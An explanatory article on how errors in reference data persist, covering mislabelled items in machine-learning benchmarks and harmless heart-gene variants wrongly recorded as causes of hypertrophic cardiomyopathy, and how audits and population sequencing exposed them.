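# Flawed reference data in evaluations: why errors last for years and how audits find them

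## What reference data is and how errors in it stay hidden

Reference data is whatever an evaluation treats as correct, such as the answer key of an exam, the diagnosis filed with a scan, or the healthy volunteers with whom researchers compare their patients. The evaluation measures how closely a result agrees with it. A system's error lowers its score, which gives somebody a reason to investigate, but an error in the reference data either looks like someone else's mistake or does not show at all. If an answer key has a misprint, a pupil who answers correctly loses a mark and the teacher thinks the pupil was careless, while a pupil who happens to make the same mistake as the key gains a mark without anyone noticing.

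Such errors can last for years. In the 2000s geneticists recorded several harmless differences in heart genes as causes of disease, and patients later received test reports that relied on those records. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with recorded answers. One popular benchmark of scanned documents was in use for about a decade before *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reported a check of all 400,000 of its labels.

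### Labels, control groups and baselines

A label is the recorded answer to one item, and an answer key is a list of such answers. To measure how well its spam filter works, an email provider needs messages marked "spam" or "not spam", and the marks often come from users, who make mistakes. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites error rates of 3% to 7% for people who sort messages on request, while a good filter erred on less than 0.5% of carefully labelled mail. In that situation, the filter is more accurate than the labels used to grade it. A label error is a recorded answer that is wrong by a stated criterion. The criterion is needed because two careful people can disagree about whether an unwanted newsletter is spam.

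A control group is the group that investigators compare cases against. Suppose thirty guests fall ill after a wedding, and all of them ate the potato salad. This is weak evidence against the salad until someone asks the guests who stayed well what they ate. If they ate the salad too, it probably didn't cause the illness. But if the investigator asks only the children's table, where the caterer served no salad, the salad will seem to be the cause no matter how many children answer.

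A baseline is the score that people or a simple method get, which evaluators compare with a system's score. A quiz app that ranks a player "above average", for example, compares the player with everyone who took the quiz before. If most of them were ten-year-olds, an adult could rank above average and still do worse than most adults.

### The genetics in brief

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the standard sequence. Everyone has many variants, and most have no noticeable effect. Laboratories classify a variant as pathogenic if they judge that it causes disease and as benign if they judge it harmless. To decide, researchers sequence a control group of people without the disease and look for the suspected variant. Finding it often in that group is strong evidence that it is benign.

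How often a variant should turn up depends on its allele frequency, which is the share of chromosomes in a population, rather than the share of people, that carry it. Apart from the sex chromosomes, each person has two copies of every chromosome, one from each parent. If the allele frequency is p and the two copies are independent, both lack the variant with probability (1 − p)². The share of people with at least one copy is then 1 − (1 − p)², or about 2p when p is small. Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, examined five variants with allele frequencies between 1.5% and 14.9% among black Americans. Between 2.9% and 27.1% of that population carried at least one copy, close to what the formula predicts.

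Penetrance is the share of people with a variant who have the disease. It must be low when the variant is common and the disease is rare. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, affects about one person in 500, or 0.2%. If 27.1% of a population carry a variant, then even if every patient carried it, only about 0.7% of carriers (0.2/27.1) would have the disease, so the variant cannot be a strong cause of it.

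The same kind of counting shows how a control group can miss a variant. If a variant has allele frequency p, a group of n people, who have 2n chromosomes, contains no copy of it with probability (1 − p)²ⁿ. One of the variants that Manrai and colleagues studied has an allele frequency of 1.57% among black Americans and 0.0122% among white Americans. A control group of 100 black Americans would have about a 96% chance of containing it, and a group of 100 white Americans about a 2% chance. A researcher with the second group would almost certainly find no carriers, and could take their absence as a sign that the variant is pathogenic. Recruiting ten times as many white controls would raise the chance to only about 22%.

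### Random and systematic errors

The main problem with the control group in this example is that it was drawn from the wrong people, not that it was too small. Statisticians distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of an item's content, from systematic errors, which follow a rule or affect a particular group. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. Random error, such as a tired annotator occasionally clicking the wrong button, adds noise to a comparison between two systems, but a longer test can make up for it. Systematic error leads to wrong conclusions even in large samples, because every additional item has the same fault.

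Most label errors that matter in practice seem to be systematic. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people check suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and concluded that the errors were primarily systematic. This fits how people make mistakes, since someone labelling photographs is more likely to mark a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player.

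A test set can also look accurate on average despite systematic errors. Suppose one clinic supplied a tenth of the records in a medical test set, and half of its labels are wrong while all the others are correct. The test set is still 95% correct, and a spot check of twenty records would find one error on average, which a reviewer could easily attribute to chance.

A single error can be repeated many times when new benchmarks copy earlier data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answers from two established benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), into later benchmarks whose builders had assumed the original answers were correct. Some of those errors recur across many generated versions of the same question.

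### What a wrong label does to a score

Let e be the share of items with a wrong label, and let a be a system's accuracy on the correctly labelled rest. The correctly labelled items make up a share 1 − e of the test and contribute a(1 − e) to the score. On a wrongly labelled item the system earns a point only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Call the share of wrongly labelled items on which it does so r. These items contribute re, and therefore

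measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + re.

In a test of 1,000 items with e = 5%, 50 labels are wrong. A system that never reproduces a wrong label (r = 0) and is right on 60% of the correctly labelled items (a = 60%) scores 57%. Of its 430 misses, 380 are its own errors and 50, about 12%, come from wrong labels. A developer who reads a sample of these misses will mostly find the system's own errors. If the system improves to a = 99%, it scores about 94%, and only nine or ten of its 59 or 60 misses are its own. Wrong labels account for the rest, about 84%. The same 50 faulty items become conspicuous only once most of the genuine misses are gone, which is why people notice many label errors only when systems become strong.

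(Setting r to zero is a simplification for the weaker system, which will sometimes hit on the recorded wrong answer by accident. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, r would be about 13%, which adds less than a point to the score.)

Measurements on real data fit this picture. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and relies on other researchers' human relabelling of its 50,000 validation images. By that relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, gets wrong, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group get wrong. An earlier relabelling by another procedure puts the overall share at 15.7%, so the level depends on the criterion, but the share rises steeply under both.

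The same pattern appears in tests of language models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) inspected questions from fifteen older benchmarks where at least one leading model had missed the recorded answer. Faulty questions or answers accounted for 48% of the models' misses on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems. Developers considered many of the fifteen benchmarks saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the test to separate them, and blamed the remaining misses on bad labels. That explanation was only partly right, and it hid real failures, since almost every model still made genuine mistakes on the cleaned version of almost every benchmark.

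### When systems reproduce the wrong answer

Everything above assumes a low r. But a system that has learned from material labelled by the same people, or under the same mistaken rule, will often give the recorded wrong answer, and then the error stays hidden even if the system is strong. The table compares r = 0 with r = 80%, keeping e at 5%.

| Accuracy on correctly labelled items | Score if r = 0 | Wrong labels among misses if r = 0 | Score if r = 80% | Wrong labels among misses if r = 80% |
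|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 12% | 61% | 3% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% | 89.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 51% | 94.25% | 17% |
| 99% | 94.05% | 84% | 98.05% | 51% |

In the bottom right-hand case, the score looks excellent, and 40 of the 50 wrong labels do not appear among the misses. At r = 100%, none of the 50 would appear there.

An r of 80% is plausible. Larson and Leach measured 75.8% for a leading document model, LayoutLMv3, on test pages whose labels they had corrected. The figures for photographs are lower. Northcutt and colleagues found that a large classifier, NASNet, reproduced 19.6% of the wrong ImageNet labels in their corrected set, and a small one, ResNet-18, only 6.5%. Both figures are probably too low, because they began their search for errors with labels that a classifier had rejected, and so missed many of the wrong labels that classifiers reproduce. Guo's counts do not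 have this problem. ResNet-50's answer differed from the recorded label on about a quarter of all images, and 28% of those images had wrong labels, which is 7% of the whole set. Since 11.1% of the set is mislabelled, the classifier must have given the recorded wrong answer on the remaining 4%, which makes r somewhat over a third.

Differences in r can also reverse a ranking. For two systems on the same test, the gap in measured accuracy is (a₁ − a₂)(1 − e) + (r₁ − r₂)e. If both reproduce wrong labels equally often, the second term is zero and label errors shrink the gap only slightly, from 2 points to 1.9 when e is 5%. But suppose, at the same e, one system has a = 98% and r = 10%, and the other has a = 96% and r = 80%. The less accurate system then scores higher, 95.2% against 93.6%, because it reproduces more of the key's wrong labels.

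Evaluators have long known about this. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its errors and the labeller's are not independent. Cormack and Kołcz give an example from spam filtering. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. The measured rate is 5.5% if all of the filter's errors fall on mislabelled messages, because with only two possible answers its errors match the wrong labels. The rate is 6.5% if none of its errors fall on mislabelled messages. A filter with a true error rate of 1% can have a measured rate anywhere from 5% to 7%, so it can appear more accurate than the first filter.

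Comparing answers from many systems sometimes works well for finding errors in reference data. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve language models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 medical questions. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the recorded one. A newer model audited the 107 recorded answers and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Those 65 are worth a doctor's review, but they are not yet proven errors, because models also share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong by the key, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, against 26% to 27% when the analysis paired answers from unrelated questions. Some of that agreement will come from wrong keys and some from common misconceptions,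 and the rates alone don't show how much comes from each.

The larger blind spot is faulty questions on which every model agrees with the key. Vendrow and colleagues point out that their search misses these, so their error counts are lower bounds. Guo's figures give a rough estimate of how much a strict search of this type can miss. Of the roughly 5,500 mislabeled images in the whole set, about 1,100 were among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. For the other four fifths, at least one classifier gave the recorded wrong answer.

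## 2002–2008: harmless heart-gene variants are recorded as causes of disease

In genetics too, the errors that lasted were ones that later results repeatedly agreed with. Between 2002 and 2007, five research groups each found a variant in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and linked it to the disease. All five are harmless, as Manrai and colleagues concluded in 2016, but by then a laboratory had reported two of them to patients as pathogenic.

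### What a genetic result means for a family

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a disease in which the muscle of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, thickens without another evident cause. It is best known for killing young athletes, but people of any age can have it, and its effects range from no symptoms to severe heart failure. The disease is dominant, meaning that one altered copy of a gene is enough to cause it, so a patient's child usually has a 50% chance of inheriting the altered copy.

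A genetic result seldom changes the patient's own treatment and matters mostly to relatives. Those who carry the variant return for heart examinations over many years and may have to give up some sports. Those who don't carry it can stop coming. If the variant is harmless, the first group worries for nothing and the second gets false reassurance, which is more dangerous. Suppose the real cause is an undetected variant on a different chromosome. A child then inherits the real cause with probability one half, whether or not the child has the harmless variant. Half of the children who test negative are still at risk, and nobody is examining their hearts. (If the harmless variant and the real cause lie on opposite copies of the same gene, it is worse, because nearly every child without the harmless variant has the real cause.)

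*Familial hypertrophic cardiomyopathy associated with cardiac β-myosin heavy chain* (Frazier and colleagues, 2008) described a family that such a test would have misled. According to NCBI's *NM_000363.5(TNNI3):c.244C>T (p.Pro82Ser) AND Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy 7*, an entry in a US government catalogue of variants, the mother was a 32-year-old African American woman with severe disease. She carried one suspected variant in the gene MYH7 and another, P82S, in the gene TNNI3. Her eight-year-old daughter, who was already ill, had only the MYH7 variant, while her 13-year-old son, who was still healthy, had only P82S. Testing the children for P82S alone would have cleared the daughter and put the son under surveillance.

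A wrong result can also affect treatment when the diagnosis is in doubt. Manrai and colleagues give the example of a young athlete with a slightly thickened heart and a family history of sudden death. A false report of a pathogenic variant could make an implanted defibrillator seem more useful than it would be.

### How a variant became a published cause

Researchers typically sequenced a few genes already linked to the disease in a group of patients. They then looked for each variant they found in unrelated healthy people and, where they could get samples, in the patients' families. Some groups also tested in the laboratory whether the variant changed how the protein behaved.

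García-Castro, Reguero and colleagues (2003), in *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, sequenced parts of two genes in 30 patients from Asturias in northern Spain and looked for every variant they found in 200 healthy controls. Two new variants were absent from the controls. One of them, MYH7 M822V, had further support, because neither of the patient's parents carried it and it must have arisen anew in her. The case for the other, TNNT2 K247R, rested on one severely ill carrier and the empty search of the controls. (The name K247R means that at position 247 of the protein the amino acid arginine, R, replaces lysine, K.)

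Manrai and colleagues went back to the original studies of all five variants and recorded what each had done.

| Variant | Year | Country | Patients | Controls | Laboratory test of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNNI3 P82S | 2002 | United States | 31 | 85 | No |
| TNNT2 K247R | 2003 | Spain | 30 | 200 | No |
| MYBPC3 G278E | 2003 | France | 197 | 100 | No |
| OBSCN R4344Q | 2007 | Japan | 144 | 288 | Yes |
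| JPH2 G505S | 2007 | Japan | 195 | 236 | Yes |

*Sarcomere protein gene mutations in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy of the elderly* (Niimura, Patton and colleagues, 2002) had the fewest controls of the studies. The patients were 18 women and 13 men whose disease had appeared late in life. Seven of the eight variants found in them, including P82S, were absent from just over 170 control chromosomes, or about 85 people. The patient with P82S had no family history of the disease, so testing relatives could do little to show whether the variant caused it. Nearly all mammals, birds and amphibians have the same amino acid at that position, which suggests that the protein needs it there and that changing it could be harmful.

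Laboratory tests seemed to strengthen the evidence that two of the variants cause disease. One was R4344Q, which alters obscurin, a giant muscle protein. Arimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2007), in *Structural analysis of obscurin gene in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, found it in one patient. In their experiments, the altered protein bound less well to titin, one of its partners, and was less often in its usual place in the cell. This suggested how the variant might cause the disease. But Fukuzawa, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *When is an obscurin variant pathogenic?*, measured the binding again and found no significant difference. The dissociation constant, which is lower when two proteins bind more tightly, was 7.8 ± 1.7 micromolar for the normal protein and 6.6 ± 1.2 micromolar for the altered one.

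Mice that another group bred with R4344Q developed irregular heartbeats. Fukuzawa and colleagues suspect that this effect, if it comes from the variant, occurs only in mouse hearts, which beat about ten times as fast as human ones and handle calcium differently. Even a real effect in a cell or a mouse would be weak evidence that the variant causes disease in people, since up to 15% of African Americans carry it.

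The second variant with a laboratory test was JPH2 G505S, although the abstract of Matsushita, Furukawa and colleagues (2007), in *Mutation of junctophilin type 2 associated with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, relies on a statistical comparison. They found four copies among the 296 chromosomes of 148 unrelated Japanese patients and none among the 472 chromosomes of 236 Japanese controls. If the variant has nothing to do with the disease, the probability that all four copies fall among the patients is

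(296/768) × (295/767) × (294/766) × (293/765) ≈ 0.022.

Matsushita's group had tested two variants, so they doubled this figure to 0.044, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. The doubling allowed for two variants in one gene, but not for the many genes that researchers in many countries were searching. A search of that size will produce one-in-fifty coincidences. *JUNCTOPHILIN 2; JPH2*, an entry in OMIM, a catalogue of genes and inherited conditions, records that one of the four patients also carried two variants in MYH7, a gene with a well-established role in the disease.

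### What an empty search of the controls is worth

The MYBPC3 variant G278E has an allele frequency of 0.0157 among black Americans and 0.000122 among white Americans, so a search of 100 black controls would very probably find it, but a search of 100 white controls would almost certainly miss it. A variant that causes a rare disease would almost certainly be absent from 100 healthy controls. A harmless variant as common as G278E would be absent from 100 black controls only about 4% of the time, so finding none there is about 24 times as likely for a pathogenic variant as for a harmless one, which is strong evidence that the variant causes disease. In 100 white controls, G278E would be absent about 98% of the time, which makes the ratio 1.02. Finding none there is almost no evidence, although a paper would report both results in the same words.

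In a mixed group the probabilities of a miss multiply. Take 200 controls, 20 of them black and 180 white, with 40 and 360 chromosomes. The chance of seeing G278E at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0157)⁴⁰ × (1 − 0.000122)³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.49,

or about 50%, as Manrai and colleagues also calculate. If all 200 were white it would be about 5%, and a researcher would need roughly 2,800 white controls to match the mixed group.

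The size of the control group also matters. Manrai and colleagues wrote that 100 controls was then the accepted minimum and probably still too few. If a variant has an allele frequency of 0.1%, there is only an 18% chance that any of 100 controls of the right ancestry will carry it. About 0.2% of people carry such a variant, the same share as have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from all causes.

Ancestry probably doesn't explain all five errors. The two Japanese studies compared Japanese patients with Japanese controls. K247R is also fairly common among white people. By Manrai and colleagues' figures, 2.9% of white Americans carry it. At that rate, the 200 Spanish controls should have included about six carriers, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.3%. The variant may be much rarer in Asturias, or the test may have missed it. García-Castro and colleagues sequenced the patients'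 DNA but examined the controls by single-strand conformation analysis, which detects variants indirectly, from how DNA strands move through a gel, and can overlook some.

### The Paris patients and their controls

The mismatch is clearest for G278E. Richard, Charron and colleagues (2003), in *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, sequenced nine genes in 197 unrelated patients and reported 97 different disease-causing mutations in 124 of them. Sixty of the mutations were new. With nearly as many mutations as patients, most can have appeared only once or twice, and the new ones had no earlier record to check. Separating harmful variants from harmless ones therefore depended mostly on the controls.

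The paper described most of the patients as European, and Richard later told Manrai and colleagues that some were of African ancestry. The published descriptions don't establish whether the 100 controls were mainly European. If they were, G278E was unlikely to appear among them.

Giving the patient and control groups the same mix of ancestries would not have solved the problem. If one in twenty people in each group had African ancestry, the five controls of African ancestry would have raised the chance of seeing G278E among the controls to only about 17%. For a variant found in one patient, the useful controls are people who share that patient's ancestry, and the other 95 would have added very little.

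In such a study, patients of African ancestry are also likely to carry more harmless variants that European controls lack, and any of these could be mistaken for a cause of disease. Manrai and colleagues compared public sequence data from 61 African Americans and 85 Utah residents of northern and western European descent. In MYBPC3, they found 66 sites that varied only among the African Americans and 15 that varied only among the Utah residents. In TNNI3, the counts were 45 and 6.

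### Into the database and the patients' reports

The Human Gene Mutation Database, which experts compile from published papers, listed all five variants as disease-causing. Its references led to the same original studies that Manrai and colleagues found in their search. Anyone who checked the database against the literature would have found that they agreed, but only because both relied on the same evidence. In early 2016 the database still listed four of the five in its most serious category, "disease-causing mutation". Its curators had added a question mark to the fifth, R4344Q, in September 2012.

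Between 2005 and 2007, the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine in Boston sent seven patients genetic test reports that wrongly classified P82S or G278E as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. In five of the reports, that variant was the most serious one listed. The patients were aged 15 to 75. Five had African ancestry, although only 8% of the laboratory's patients were black. The records did not give the ancestry of the other two.

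Another six patients received reports that labeled P82S or G278E "unknown significance" or "pathogenicity debated". The laboratory had called P82S pathogenic in 2005 but gave its significance as unknown from 2006, and it made the same change for G278E in 2008. It later reclassified both as benign. Manrai and colleagues could not tell from the records whether anyone had contacted the families again.

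### Why ordinary practice did not expose the error

Laboratories mostly tested people who were already ill. Of the 13 patients in Boston, 12 had a diagnosis, features or symptoms of the disease, and the other, a 12-year-old, had a family history of it. About 3.1% of black Americans carry at least one copy of G278E, so a laboratory that tests 100 black patients will find about three carriers, whatever the cause of their illness. Each carrier looks like another case caused by the variant. Researchers found G278E again in later studies of patients, and without suitable controls, these findings could only strengthen the belief that it caused disease.

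Evidence from families could also mislead doctors. In the earlier example, the real cause of the patient's disease lies undetected on another chromosome. If everyone who inherits that cause becomes ill, half of the patient's children with the harmless variant will be ill, compared with 0.2% of the general population. A doctor who looked only at carriers of the harmless variant would conclude that it causes the disease with a penetrance of 50%.

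That figure would not have seemed surprising. In *Mutations in the gene for cardiac myosin-binding protein C and late-onset familial hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (1998), only 68 of 117 adults under 50 with a MYBPC3 mutation (58%) had a thickened heart. Rodríguez-García, Monserrat and colleagues also describe a link between mutations in this gene and mild, late-onset disease in *Screening mutations in myosin binding protein C3 gene*. García-Castro and colleagues found that a patient's sister and daughter carried another TNNT2 variant without any thickening, and took this as an example of how widely the disease varies among carriers. They may well have been right about that variant, since real causes of this disease do have healthy carriers. But the same explanation could be given for healthy carriers of harmless variants, which removed the most obvious objection to calling those variants causes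 of disease.

Checking relatives who lack the variant can reveal the error, because half of them will be ill as well. But those relatives stop having check-ups after a negative test, so the wrong label made the error less likely to be discovered.

Frazier and colleagues tested 100 healthy African Americans and found that 3% carried P82S, fifteen times the share of people who have the disease. At that rate, testing 85 African American controls in the original study would have given a better than 90% chance of finding a carrier. Frazier's group still proposed that P82S worsens the disease in people who already have it, and that carriers "might be at increased risk of late-onset cardiac hypertrophy".

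The proposal was somewhat plausible, because the first known carrier had fallen ill late in life and the usual prevalence of one in 500 comes from a survey of young adults, which would miss such cases. But healthy young carriers could not count as evidence against a hypothesis about disease in old age. Testing it would have required comparing older carriers with older people who lacked the variant, and finding more carriers among patients could not replace that comparison.

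Later papers and catalogues repeated the early interpretations. The abstract of a South African study, *Diagnostic disparity and identification of two TNNI3 gene mutations* (2015), still listed P82S among "previously described HCM-causing mutations" (HCM is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy). NCBI's entry for P82S, last updated in November 2024, shows a commercial laboratory's 2018 classification, "likely benign", beside OMIM's, "risk factor". OMIM's classification dates from July 2008 and cites only the papers by Niimura and colleagues and Frazier and colleagues.

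## 2008–2016: population sequencing contradicts the disease records

To correct these records, geneticists needed to know how common each listed variant was in the general population, among people of different ancestries. Testing more patients could not have corrected them, because a harmless variant turns up in patients about as often as in anyone else. Between 2008 and 2016, three large sequencing projects measured these frequencies, which were far too high for the records to be right.

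### Whom the projects sequenced

The 1000 Genomes Project, which began in 2008, sequenced volunteers from around the world. Its first main release, described in *An integrated map of genetic variation from 1,092 human genomes* (2012), covered 14 populations. The final release included 2,504 people. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* (Sharo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that 661 of them had African ancestry, 504 East Asian, 503 European, 489 South Asian and 347 Latino. All were adults well enough to sign a consent form.

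The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) ran the Exome Sequencing Project, which read only the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. Akey (2011), in *Analysis of 2,440 human exomes*, says the project aimed to find new genes that contribute to heart, lung and blood disorders. By June 2012, the project's public data covered 4,300 white Americans and 2,203 black Americans.

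The Exome Aggregation Consortium (ExAC) pooled exomes that other research groups had already sequenced. It started with 91,796 exomes and removed poor-quality samples, close relatives and people with severe childhood diseases, which left 60,706 people (Lek, Karczewski and colleagues, 2016, *Analysis of protein-coding genetic variation in 60,706 humans*). Of these, 33,370 were Europeans from outside Finland, 5,203 African or black American and 4,327 East Asian. Most of the others were South Asian, Latino or Finnish.

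Most ExAC participants had originally joined studies of some disease, and these samples were not random samples of healthy people. But the argument against the records depends only on the samples not having a much higher proportion of patients with the rare disease in question than the population does. Andreasen, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *New population-based exome data*, found the recruitment rules for nine of the twelve groups in the NHLBI project. None of those nine had specifically recruited people with heart disease, and at least two had excluded them.

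The samples were also much larger than the old control groups. A harmless variant with an allele frequency of 0.1% has an 18% chance of appearing in a control group of 100 people, but a 99% chance of appearing among the NHLBI project's 2,203 black Americans.

### Too many carriers for the disease

Let D be the share of a population that has a dominant disease, and c the share that carries at least one variant from a list of supposed causes. Let f be the share of those carriers who are ill, which is the average penetrance. People who both carry a listed variant and have the disease make up cf of the population. They cannot outnumber everyone who has the disease, so cf ≤ D, and therefore

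f ≤ D/c.

If every listed variant caused the disease in everyone who carried it, the share of people carrying one could not exceed the disease's prevalence, which is 0.2% for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. If 10% of people carry a listed variant, at most one carrier in fifty can have the disease. The calculation needs only a count of carriers and a separate estimate of prevalence, so it could be done even though the NHLBI project released no clinical data.

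A recessive disease requires two altered copies of a gene, so people with only one are normally healthy and don't contradict the disease record. *Where genotype is not predictive of phenotype* lists several other reasons why healthy people may carry damaging variants. For instance, the carrier may not need the protein, or the disease may start late in life or develop only in combination with other genes or environmental factors.

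The first surveys of the 1000 Genomes data found many such variants. The Sanger Institute's *Nobody's perfect* (2012) reported that a healthy person carries about 400 potentially damaging variants on average. "Potentially damaging" is a prediction about the protein, so this figure alone did not show that any record was wrong. Comparisons with the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD) were more troubling. Cassa, Tong and Jordan (2013), in *Large Numbers of Genetic Variants Considered to Be Pathogenic Are Common in Asymptomatic Individuals*, found that the average participant had two copies of 294 variants previously identified as pathogenic, and one copy of another 942. Of the variants they checked, 2,837 had an allele frequency of at least 5%, so about one person in ten or more carries each of them.

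No healthy adult has close to 294 genetic diseases. Some of the entries probably recorded only a statistical link with a disease, which HGMD files in separate categories. *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes* cites an earlier survey of the project's pilot data that counted 40 to 110 variants per person in the "disease-causing" category. The paper's own estimate of medically important findings was much lower because its researchers checked the evidence for each variant by hand. Their low count suggests that many database entries had little supporting evidence.

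Cassa and colleagues left open whether the variants were errors or had lower penetrance than thought. Diseases whose frequency doctors know fairly well can help decide between these explanations.

### Cardiomyopathy variants in 6,503 people

Andreasen and colleagues in Copenhagen collected the variants that HGMD and a specialist database listed as causing three inherited diseases of the heart muscle. They excluded entries that the databases marked as doubtful and looked for the rest in the NHLBI project's data.

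| Disease | Listed variants found in the NHLBI data | Carriers | People with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 94 of 687 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 500 |
| Dilated cardiomyopathy (an enlarged, weak left ventricle) | 58 of 337 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy (fat and scar tissue replace muscle) | 38 of 209 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |

The 94 variants listed for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy had 1,672 carriers, while a group of this size should include about 13 patients with the disease. The total counts anyone with two listed variants twice, but that makes little difference to the conclusion, because one variant, TNNT2 K247R, had 722 carriers, or 11% of the sample.

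Fourteen of the 94 variants each had at least about as many carriers as the expected number of patients. Removing these would eliminate most of the excess, but the other 80 variants together had about 200 carriers. Andreasen and colleagues were cautious about those, since a variant with one or two carriers in 6,503 people could well cause disease.

They also ran the listed variants through PolyPhen-2, a program that predicts whether a change damages a protein. It classified 43% of the 94 variants as benign, compared with 18% of the listed variants that did not appear in the NHLBI data. These predictions can be wrong, but they don't depend on the carrier counts. Traditional evidence had not kept doubtful variants off the list, since 16 of the 94 had altered a protein's behaviour in laboratory tests and 18 had some support from family studies.

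Two other studies looked for dilated-cardiomyopathy variants in population data. *Evaluating pathogenicity of rare variants from dilated cardiomyopathy in the exome era* (2012) reports 33 of 197 published variants (17%) in the NHLBI data. *Analyses of more than 60,000 exomes* (2016), a later study from Andreasen's laboratory by Nouhravesh, Ahlberg and colleagues, reports 148 of 473 (31%) in ExAC. At a prevalence of one in 2,500, a sample the size of ExAC would include about 24 people with the disease, so some genuine causes should appear in it and the 31% is not an error rate. As databases grow, finding a variant in them becomes weaker evidence that it is harmless, and its frequency matters more.

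### Undiagnosed disease and low penetrance

Undiagnosed illness among carriers probably does not explain why the records for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy conflict with the sequencing data. If it did, up to a quarter of Americans would have the disease without knowing it. The prevalence of one in 500 comes from ultrasound scans of 4,111 young adults, so it already includes undiagnosed cases, though not disease that begins in middle age or later.

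Andreasen and colleagues looked for such disease in 534 people aged 55 to 75 with no history of heart problems. They tested these people for seven of the listed variants, which did not include the five harmless variants from the original studies of 2002 to 2007. Thirty-four people carried at least one of the seven. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is abnormal in 75% to 95% of patients with hypertrophic or arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy. But only one of the 34 carriers had an ECG with signs of any of these diseases, and that person died at 73 without a diagnosis of cardiomyopathy.

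The group acknowledged that ultrasound would have been a better test, and choosing people without heart problems favoured normal results. But if the variants caused much disease, leaving out heart patients should also have made carriers rarer. Instead, carriers were about as common as among white Americans in the NHLBI data. The similar frequencies also make sequencing errors an unlikely explanation, because the group used a different laboratory method.

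Sharo and colleagues avoided the problem of missed diagnoses by choosing 48 metabolic disorders for which California screens newborns. About one baby in 3,200 has one of them, so fewer than one case would be expected among the 2,504 people in the 1000 Genomes Project. Both HGMD and ClinVar, the US government's catalogue of variants, implied more cases than that. Most of the people they implied were ill grew up in countries without newborn screening, where early treatment was unlikely. HGMD's list wrongly marked people of African ancestry as ill significantly more often than other people, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed common variants.

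ExAC let researchers recontact individual carriers. Researchers had reported that the variant CIRH1A R565W causes a recessive childhood liver disease that patients survive only with a transplant. Four Latino participants in ExAC had two copies of the variant. None had a history of liver disease, and the two whom researchers recontacted had normal liver function. The original report had used careful family studies, so the variant may contribute to the disease in combination with something else, but two copies are clearly not enough to cause it.

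Low penetrance is harder to rule out than undiagnosed disease. Andreasen and colleagues noted that even a penetrance of 20%, which researchers have reported for some genuine causes, would be too high for the list to be correct. It would produce about 330 patients among 1,672 carriers, against the expected 13. For only 13 carriers to be patients, the average penetrance would have to be below 1%, even if the listed variants explained every case.

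Studies of the general population find that very few carriers of some variants that databases still accept as disease-causing have the disease. In *Prevalence and Disease Expression of Pathogenic and Likely Pathogenic Variants Associated With Inherited Cardiomyopathies*, Bourfiss, van Vugt and colleagues (2022) searched the exomes of 200,643 participants in the UK Biobank health study. One in 149 carried a variant classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Excluding two unusually common variants lowered this to one in 250, still twice the prevalence of the disease. Across the three cardiomyopathies studied, only 1.2% to 3.1% of carriers had a diagnosis of cardiomyopathy or of heart failure without earlier coronary disease.

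Heart scans of 130 undiagnosed carriers of the hypertrophic cardiomyopathy variants found little hidden disease. None had a heart wall 15 millimetres thick, the usual threshold for a diagnosis, though two came close. But not all the variants were harmless. Carriers had about three times the odds of a diagnosis as other people, and when people with the two common variants were excluded, the undiagnosed carriers had slightly thicker heart walls than the controls (8.5 against 8.1 millimetres). So finding more carriers than patients does not prove that a variant is harmless, particularly if the excess is only twofold.

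To separate a weak cause from a harmless variant, researchers have to compare patients with other people of the same ancestry. If p₁ is the share of patients who carry a variant and p₀ the share of the whole population, then

penetrance = D × p₁/p₀.

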